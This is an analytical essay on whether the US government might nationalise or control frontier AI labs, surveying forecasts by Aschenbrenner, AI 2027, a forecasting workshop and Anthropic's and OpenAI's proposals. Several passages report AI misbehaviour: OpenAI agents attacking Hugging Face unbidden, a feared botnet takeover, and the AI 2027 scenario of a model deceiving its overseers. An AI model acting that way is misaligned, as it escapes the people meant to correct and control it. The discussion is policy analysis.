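Karp's argument would be more convincing if he explained why Congress would choose ownership over cheaper remedies. It could tax the companies, compel them to supply the military, or do both. Each remedy would satisfy one group of critics without the government having to buy a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Politicians in both parties also attacked social media companies for years without nationalizing any of them. Karp has good reason to expect more state control if AI destroys many jobs, but he has not shown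 that it would take the form of nationalization.

The Hollywood comparison also understates the difficulty. Film ratings cost the studios little, and nobody lost a career because of them. Under an agreement to protect office workers, AI companies would limit or share the income their investors are counting on.

### Musk's reply

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, replied "Good point" to Karp on social media, according to Futurism. He could have meant that nationalization was coming, that the other labs were treating the military badly, or that Karp had put it well. The reply is too ambiguous to count Musk among those who predict a takeover.

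Musk has said more about supervision. At the British summit in November 2023, he called for an independent referee that could observe the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. In September 2026 he backed the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Musk's referee would have less power than the agency Amodei wants, and neither would own or run a lab. Musk has a direct interest in the question because xAI was one of the three companies Trump named when he talked about taking stakes.

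### Andreessen's account of meetings in 2024

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm hosted Karp's talk, says Biden administration officials were planning something close to a takeover. In interviews after the November 2024 election, he said he and his partner Ben Horowitz had met senior officials in Washington in May 2024. By his account, the officials told them not to bother funding AI startups, because the government would let only two or three large companies exist, protect them from competition and control what they did. He also claimed officials were prepared to classify areas of mathematics, as the government had done with parts of physics in the nuclear era.

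If Andreessen's account is accurate, the officials were describing a takeover, because the state would direct private companies. But the account is one participant's recollection, and he did not name the officials in those interviews. They may have been predicting how the market would develop rather than announcing a policy. Andreessen also told the story after backing Trump, and his firm invests in the kind of startups that such a policy would have destroyed.

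The administration's published policy was quite different. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download and recommended monitoring them for danger instead. A government that wanted only two or three AI companies would probably not have left these models unrestricted. Officials sometimes say in private what they would not put in a report, so the policy doesn't disprove the account, but it is a good reason not to treat the account as evidence of a settled plan.

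### Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Alexandr Wang made one of the most detailed arguments against a government project before he joined Meta. In March 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A commission that advises Congress on China had recently recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The three authors argued that such a program would make the world more dangerous:

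- The United States could not keep it secret, because the data centers would be too large to hide and foreign spies would target the staff.
- China would expect a successful program to give the United States lasting military dominance, so it would not just wait for the result.
- It could steal the models, sabotage the training or, in the worst case, attack the data centers.

They expected the threat of sabotage to deter every major power from racing for sole control of superintelligence, and compared this to nuclear deterrence. They objected to a national race for dominance but not to government control in general. They called for tighter government control of advanced chips and better protection of model weights, and they expected governments to be able to disable dangerous foreign projects.

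By the paper's reasoning, China would also have reason to sabotage a private American company close to superintelligence, especially if it assumed that the US government would use the result. Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead its superintelligence work, so the same reasoning would apply to his own lab if it got far enough ahead.

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg published a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He wanted individuals to have powerful AI and use it for their own goals, and he criticized others in the industry who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally. That preference counts against a single government project, which would centralize AI development about as much as possible. But he was mainly contrasting Meta with its competitors, and he didn't forecast in the essay what governments will do.

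Microsoft's leaders have favored rules and supervision for AI. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised Hassabis's standards body, as did Altman. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in October 2026 that the year's incidents had been sobering and that the world urgently needed AI safety legislation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told Axios around the end of November that "there is no path forward without regulation". None of the three Microsoft leaders' remarks mentions state ownership, which would affect the company both as an AI developer and as a large shareholder in OpenAI.

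Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the analogy between AI chips and atomic bombs, which often leads people to favor state control. His reason is that people use Nvidia's chips for video games, medical imaging and logistics, and he recommends them to his own family. The Cairo Review takes this as a warning that lab leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons help make the case for a state takeover. Huang is right that most uses of the chips are harmless, but that doesn't settle who should control the few models that are dangerous. He also has a commercial interest in rejecting the analogy, since Nvidia would lose customers if governments based controls on it.

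### The heads of Chinese labs

In China, the state already steers private labs. The Cairo Review predicts formal nationalization there only in unusual conditions, such as a lab that has become indispensable but resists official guidance, a war over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough that leaves China dependent on companies with other priorities. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over computing power. A Chinese founder could therefore expect much more state control without expecting to lose the company.

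Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His public complaint was about the American government's effect on his work, not the Chinese government's.

Criticizing Beijing is much riskier for a Chinese executive. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech attacking China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they had halted the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months. Anyone running a Chinese lab today knows this, so a founder who expects the state to take control has good reason to keep quiet. A founder who expects to be left alone also has good reason to, because even a confident denial might sound like a challenge.

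Silence from a Chinese lab head is therefore weak evidence of what that person expects, and praise for official policy is not much better. Officials describe their goal for AI as "self-reliant and controllable", and an executive who repeats the phrase may only be showing loyalty. Moving staff abroad, training models in foreign data centers or setting up foreign holding companies could be stronger evidence. But executives might take these steps to get chips or investors, and the Cairo Review lists offshore computing and foreign capital structures among the things that could provoke Beijing to tighten its control.

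## Which researchers from the labs have forecast a takeover, and on what grounds?

The most definite forecasts of a government takeover have come from people who left the labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and then founded an AGI-focused investment firm, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Unlike most chief executives, both men have included years in their forecasts.

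### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence, and predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

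Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He thought the government might take ownership of the labs, but he didn't expect it to. Even without ownership, it would be a takeover if officials decided what the joint venture trained, because the state would be directing the private staff. Boeing is a loose comparison, because the Pentagon tells the company what to build for the military but not which airliners to sell. Aschenbrenner thought private companies would develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed.

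His conclusion depends on five premises:

1. AGI arrives around 2027, and AI systems that can do AI research soon turn it into superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence makes the present American arsenal obsolete, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
3. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree on this in time. A frightening demonstration might persuade them, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or they might discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.
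4. Private labs are unable to protect their models from China, their heads have no legitimate claim to so much military power, and competition pushes them to neglect safety.
5. The government responds by taking charge of the work, because regulation would be too slow.

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable, which is too strong because his conclusion depends on all five premises. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

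He insists that his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that a government project would be better than leaving superintelligence to startups. Those arguments support the forecast only if officials come to accept them, and his evidence that they will is mostly historical.

His two precedents are Covid-19 and the Manhattan Project. In February 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his early research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Both cases show that the government can act on a huge scale once officials are frightened, but they are weaker evidence of what form its response would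 take. During the pandemic the government spent billions of dollars on vaccines but left Pfizer and Moderna to run their own laboratories.

Aschenbrenner's security premise is the best supported. He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights if that became its top priority, and that the need for security is "in some sense" enough by itself to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, goes further and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets in 2024, but one case doesn't show that every lab has been penetrated. Even if the claim is true, the government could vet staff and guard data centers without deciding what the labs train. It already imposes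 strict security rules on private contractors that do classified work.

Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of what might be the world's most powerful weapon. He writes that the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the special boards of AI labs, because the public institutions have lasted for centuries. A government with superintelligence might escape those checks too, but he replies that the American military could already seize power and these institutions have so far prevented it.

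### What the government does in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in *AI 2027*, published a month-by-month scenario about an invented American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor. In their story, the US government increases its control over OpenBrain in stages:

- In late 2026, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research.
- In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best people. The president considers nationalization, but his advisers from the tech industry argue that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals the model, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.
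- In May 2027, the Pentagon contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models.
- In August 2027, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped to catch spies. It also plans how it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give OpenBrain the data centers of other American labs.
- In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo about signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee, on which officials and executives manage the company together.

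The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, which puts the American lead over China at risk. To protect that lead, the president uses the DPA in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This is close to the route Hastings-Woodhouse describes, in which the government controls AGI development by controlling the chips.

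Kokotajlo and colleagues call the merger a form of soft nationalization. After it, five to ten officials, including the president, share control of the project with five to ten executives. This is close to a government takeover, but the state still shares decisions about training. The October committee is weaker because it covers only one company.

AI 2027 does not recommend its slowdown ending, although it is the hopeful one. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, that ending gives senior company and government officials "power over the fate of humanity". AI 2027 also cites an early email in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the company's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever was objecting to a corporate structure that could let one person become a dictator. He was not asking the state to take over, but he later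 co-signed OpenAI's 2023 text that named a joint government project as an option.

### What the authors revised

Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that *AI 2027* was one scenario among many, and its authors never claimed to know that events would happen in this order. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He said a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but working through specific events can be useful even when any one version is unlikely. *AI 2027* doesn't put a probability on each government action, and it warns that the authors' uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when nearly all of those actions take place.

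Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their AI timelines. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By then the group had moved its forecast for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo said their forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. But he and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in the first quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

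The government in the scenario mostly reacts to what AI can do, so slower progress should delay its actions too. If AI has progressed at 65% of the scenario's pace since publication and continues at that rate, the Oversight Committee would appear in early 2029 instead of October 2027.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published another scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the government follows the group's advice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario, called the new one a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The government's cooperation in the scenario therefore doesn't show what the group expects from Washington.

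### Putting a number on it

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the probability of a government project. Neither Aschenbrenner's chapter nor the 2025 scenario gives that probability. The organizers asked about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming somebody builds it in the United States by 2035. The project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model. This is a strict definition, close to state direction.

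The participants' average estimate was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants also estimated how such a project might work:

| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of labs | 14% |
| The government hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
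| The government nationalizes a company partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company | 3% |

About two-thirds of the total went to a consortium or a contractor, the kinds of arrangement Aschenbrenner expected, and only about an eighth went to nationalization.

Before the discussion, the organizers gave participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the advances in AI. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AGI turns out to be more like a megaproject or earlier AI. The discussion barely changed participants' estimates. The organizers also found a 13% forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a differently worded question, whether a "government project" would develop transformative AI.

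The one-in-three estimate comes from only eleven people, and nobody can check it yet. But it is more useful than calling a takeover "inevitable", because they defined what would count as one. It is also high enough for a lab to plan for.

| Forecast | Date | Form | Trigger | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 or 2028 | Labs merge under defense contracts or in a joint venture | Officials realize that superintelligence is near, perhaps after a scare | Calls it inevitable |
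| Kokotajlo and colleagues, before the story splits | October 2027 | Officials and executives jointly manage the leading lab | A leak about a deceptive model, and fear of the company's power | One scenario among many |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | November 2027 | The president uses the DPA to merge the leading projects | The need to stay ahead of China after slowing down | One of two endings |
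| Workshop participants | By 2035, if at all | Most likely a government-led consortium | National security, especially competition with China | 34% (11–61%) |

### What would the government get?

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, wrote *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* about what would happen to a lab under government pressure. The essay leaves the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government can change the law. In its thought experiment, the government first forces Anthropic to hand over an existing model, then demands the latest one, and finally makes the company retrain it to remove its refusals.

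By jhallard's estimate, a finished model would fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter, and within a year it might be worse than what hobbyists can run on their own machines. The government would therefore need a lab that keeps producing new models, and jhallard thinks coercion would destroy the lab's ability to do so.

Researchers are the hardest part of a lab for the government to control. Nobody has a reliable method for building a frontier model, so a lab depends on the judgment of a few people. Many of them are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can leave for a competitor. The government could replace the chief executive, but it couldn't force a researcher to work 80-hour weeks. In the thought experiment, people first stop working late and start documenting everything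 to protect themselves. Then three or four key researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganize.

Computing power is easier to seize than know-how. Redirecting chip orders takes months or years, but another lab could take over a working data center within weeks if it had the staff to run it. Officials could take the weights, datasets and training code, but much of this depends on the systems of the lab that built it, and the researchers' unwritten knowledge would stay with them.

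The slowdown also compounds, because it shrinks the advantages that help a lab move quickly. A lab's users generate training data, its revenue attracts investors, and its coding models help its engineers build the next model. Investors start to worry that the government will seize the company's technology, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. In early 2026, jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months, so even a short disruption could use up much of it.

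The essay is convincing about a hostile seizure of one company but less so about a merger of all the leading labs, because researchers who quit would have fewer American competitors to join, and Congress could replace the funding that investors withdrew. jhallard writes that the essay is "not meant to be a prediction", but also calls it inevitable that the government would try to exert control, and doubts only that a forceful attempt would work.

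### Could the state run a frontier lab?

Officials may decide against a takeover if it would ruin what the government wants. Workshop participants said the government might leave AI development to companies partly because it lacks in-house expertise. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dismisses nationalization as too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI is close.

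The forecasters first reply that the state wouldn't have to run the lab itself. Aschenbrenner expects contractors and lab researchers to do the work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president rejects nationalization for fear of ruining the lab's valuable work, and the White House drops a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive when employees protest. A later merger of the labs succeeds because the heads of the other labs accept places in the new project. *AI 2027* describes what would happen if they resisted as "a huge political and legal nightmare".

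This largely answers the worry about incompetent managers, but it also makes a full takeover less necessary. *Soft Nationalization* argues that Washington probably wants control only over certain things, such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology. A government that could get this control by contract might never try to direct a lab's training.

Aschenbrenner's second reply is that a fast private lab is no use to the United States if China can steal its models. He accepts that the government will be late and clumsy, and he isn't confident that its project would be competent, but he thinks startups would be worse. The protection he wants includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and jhallard expects such measures to slow a lab down and drive people away. The government would have to judge whether the extra security was worth the lost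 speed, and neither writer offers a way to measure that.

The third reply is that losing a lab's best people would matter much less to the state if AI automates enough of the research. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems do so much of OpenBrain's research by May 2027 that losing staff over security clearances is "only somewhat costly". The essay by jhallard includes the same idea as an argument against its own main point. On this argument, a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers would fall apart under pressure, but one that needs 15 executives and a lot of AI is more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government has decades of experience handling. Nobody knows how far this automation will go.

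Aschenbrenner and jhallard therefore disagree about when a government should step in. Aschenbrenner wants it to act a couple of years before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, to allow time to secure the labs and prepare officials. By jhallard's reasoning, acting that early would do the most damage, and the government should wait until the labs depend less on their researchers. But waiting is also risky. In the AI 2027 ending where OpenBrain races ahead, the officials on the Oversight Committee have formal authority over the company, but its AI is too advanced for them to notice that it is deceiving them.

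## Which powers do the companies now want governments to have?

Anthropic has made the most detailed requests for government power. In June 2026 it wanted officials to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and by November 30 Amodei wanted them to be able to stop a training run as well. OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable AI may become, but has said less about who should enforce them. Neither company has asked the government to run labs or decide what they build.

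### Blocking a release

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules requiring labs to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. Anthropic had backed such rules while it was unclear which dangers would appear and how to test for them. Amodei thought the Mythos model had removed much of that doubt by showing that frontier models are a real threat to cybersecurity. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

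Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. Its rules would cover a model only if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay. The leading labs passed the computing threshold years ago, so in practice the company's size matters more. A small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would fall outside the rules.

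For a model above the thresholds, the framework would work in four steps:

1. The developer tests the model for four dangers and publishes a summary. The dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
2. An independent evaluator reviews the tests and the company's risk reports, and publishes the review.
3. The government can "block or deter" the model's deployment if it poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
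4. A developer that breaks the rules pays a penalty based on its global revenue, which rises with each violation.

Amodei's essay is stricter than the company page about outside testing. He wrote that a qualified third party should test the model, whereas on the company page the developer tests it and an outsider reviews that testing. A reviewer could easily miss a danger that the company never looked for. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing's 737 MAX when it left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

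"Deter" is also weaker than "block". A fine may discourage a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it can't retrieve one that people have already downloaded.

Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favoritism. In the same essay, he asked Congress to restrict the government's own use of AI by banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stopping agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. He also suggested that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. These requests overlap with the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop for the Pentagon.

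Under the June framework, Anthropic would still have decided what to train and how to use its models internally, and it would have kept the profits. The framework would have let officials block only the deployment of models.

### Stopping a training run

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

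He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own.

The second step requires government help because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. An exemption from antitrust law would give officials no control over the labs, so it is not on the scale. Altman thought the labs could start without one. He welcomed a federal framework but said the clearest need for government help was in international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

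On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. The law would let the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

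The November proposal covers dangers that arise before release, which Hastings-Woodhouse noted a veto over releases alone would miss. It is also much more intrusive for the company. Officials can't stop a dangerous training run unless they know about it, so Amodei wants a risk assessment at the start of every run and evaluators on site.

For the fifth part, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. An agency would block the training or deployment of models above a certain capability level unless safety had improved to match. He suggested no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The thresholds would be hard to apply to training, because the agency would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Labs can estimate a model's general performance from smaller models, but they are much worse at predicting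 particular abilities.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If they are right, an agency with the powers Amodei wants could only approve models it doesn't understand or stop every model above a certain size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose something close to the second option. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

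### The 60- to 90-day wait

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Labs already use their models this way. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, where an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. A lab that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

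If a lab finished a much better model every four months, a 90-day wait would mean each new model could help with its successor for only about the last month. The lab could still use older models throughout, so research would slow but not stop. A lab might also try to avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, so the law would need a fixed baseline for "significantly greater". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

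The agency's right to extend the wait could matter more than the initial 90 days. If the agency could extend it repeatedly, it could keep a lab's best model out of capabilities research indefinitely. Officials would then strongly influence how quickly the lab could build anything, though they still wouldn't choose what it built.

Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. This fits his argument for a law, since a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

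Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the extra work is finished. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as the research it has promised to postpone. These are good objections to relying on voluntary delays, and they support Amodei's case for outside evaluators.

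### What Anthropic has supported in Congress

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the November essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, a draft that the industry wrote in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay sets a much lower threshold of unacceptable risk, which can exist long before harm is imminent.

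The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, also sets a high bar. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Congress was already considering giving the government power over AI development four months before Amodei asked for it.

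Amodei has promised to make the five parts one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggested testing this promise by writing them into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

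### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy. It wanted Congress to turn the main requirements of state laws in California, New York and Illinois into national law, then stop the states from regulating the same matters. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would also measure how far AI was improving itself. Measuring and evaluating models doesn't by itself give an agency the power to stop them, so this request is close to voluntary review.

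Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't want Congress to override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. In November, Amodei said states should be free to demand more. Under OpenAI's plan, states couldn't strengthen the rules if the federal law were weak.

Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo, "People must remain in control of the future", on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They proposed two principles, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The first is that there should be a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. The second is that labs should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the initial threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor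 the models.

OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability pᵢ at each of N points, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower scores are better.

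Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute as long as every lab uses the same text. But it is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Labs train their models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, and give them tools such as web browsers. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss some of the abilities that worry officials most.

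OpenAI's two principles would require a lab to show that its safeguards were good enough before it continued. Under Anthropic's June framework, officials would have had to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk before they could block it. If the evidence were unclear, the lab would have to stop under OpenAI's rule but could proceed under Anthropic's.

According to The Free Press Journal's account, OpenAI asks for "shared standards" without saying who would set or enforce them. The government would gain no new power if the labs policed themselves, but an agency that enforced the standards by law could block training. Enforcement would also be difficult. In 2023 Altman and Brockman argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and a lasting limit on AI's intelligence might also require one.

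### A 5% stake for the public

In July, Altman reportedly suggested a 5% public stake in the leading AI companies, which would be a form of state shareholding. State shareholding ranks above a power to block on the scale, but a stake this small would give the government much less control than a power to block. SoftBank owns more than twice as much of OpenAI, and the nonprofit parent still controls the company. The government could not stop a training run or a release unless its shares came with a special veto.

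The stake would mainly be a way to share money. At the $1.4 trillion value that Asianet Newsable gave for Anthropic, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. The United States set a precedent in 2025, when it took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat.

A stake in a lab could also weaken the other powers the companies want governments to have. A government that profits from a lab loses money when it blocks one of the lab's models. Officials might then hesitate to block a dangerous release, or they might treat competitors more harshly if the state has no stake in them.

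### Employees and standards bodies

Amodei's September essay uses the title of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that frontier lab employees published in July. Some of their colleagues want to go further than either chief executive. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees can pressure a lab by complaining or leaving, but a letter gives officials no power over the lab.

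The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is hard to place on the scale because it is not yet clear whether labs would have to obey it. It would count as voluntary review if labs only promised to follow its standards, but it would have the power to block releases if the law required labs to meet those standards first. Hassabis wants his own proposed standards body to start as voluntary and later become mandatory.

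| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could stop | What the company would keep | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | The government, after an outside review | Releases | Training, internal use and profits | Power to block |
| Amodei's November outline | An agency, with help from licensed testers | Training, internal use and releases | The choice of what to build within the limits, and the profits | Power to block |
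| OpenAI's June blueprint | The lab, after CAISI's evaluation | Nothing | Training, releases and profits | Close to voluntary review |
| OpenAI's November memo | Not specified | Progress past a threshold without proof of safeguards | Everything below the threshold | Power to block if a law enforces it |
| The 5% stake | The lab's present owners and managers | Nothing, without a special veto | All decisions and 95% of the profits | State shareholding |

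### The case that these powers would replace a takeover

Other dangerous industries have stayed private under strict regulation. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show the government that a new drug is safe before selling it, and the government has never taken over the industry. Private companies own most of the country's nuclear power plants and run them under federal licenses. If a regulator can keep the public safe, officials have less reason to run the companies themselves.

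A law would also give officials a more precise tool than those they used in 2026. When the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then tried to cut the company off from military contractors. With a legal power to block a dangerous model, officials could act against that model without attacking the whole company. Embedded evaluators would make Washington less likely to learn of a major training run too late, one of the events that the Cairo Review says could push the government toward a takeover.

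But a veto only helps officials who want a lab to stop. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without conditions, and Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge mainly to stay ahead of China. A veto can't make a lab work faster or build what the military wants. Each use of it would also reduce the American lead, which Amodei hopes to protect with tighter chip export controls, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centers, and better security at the labs.

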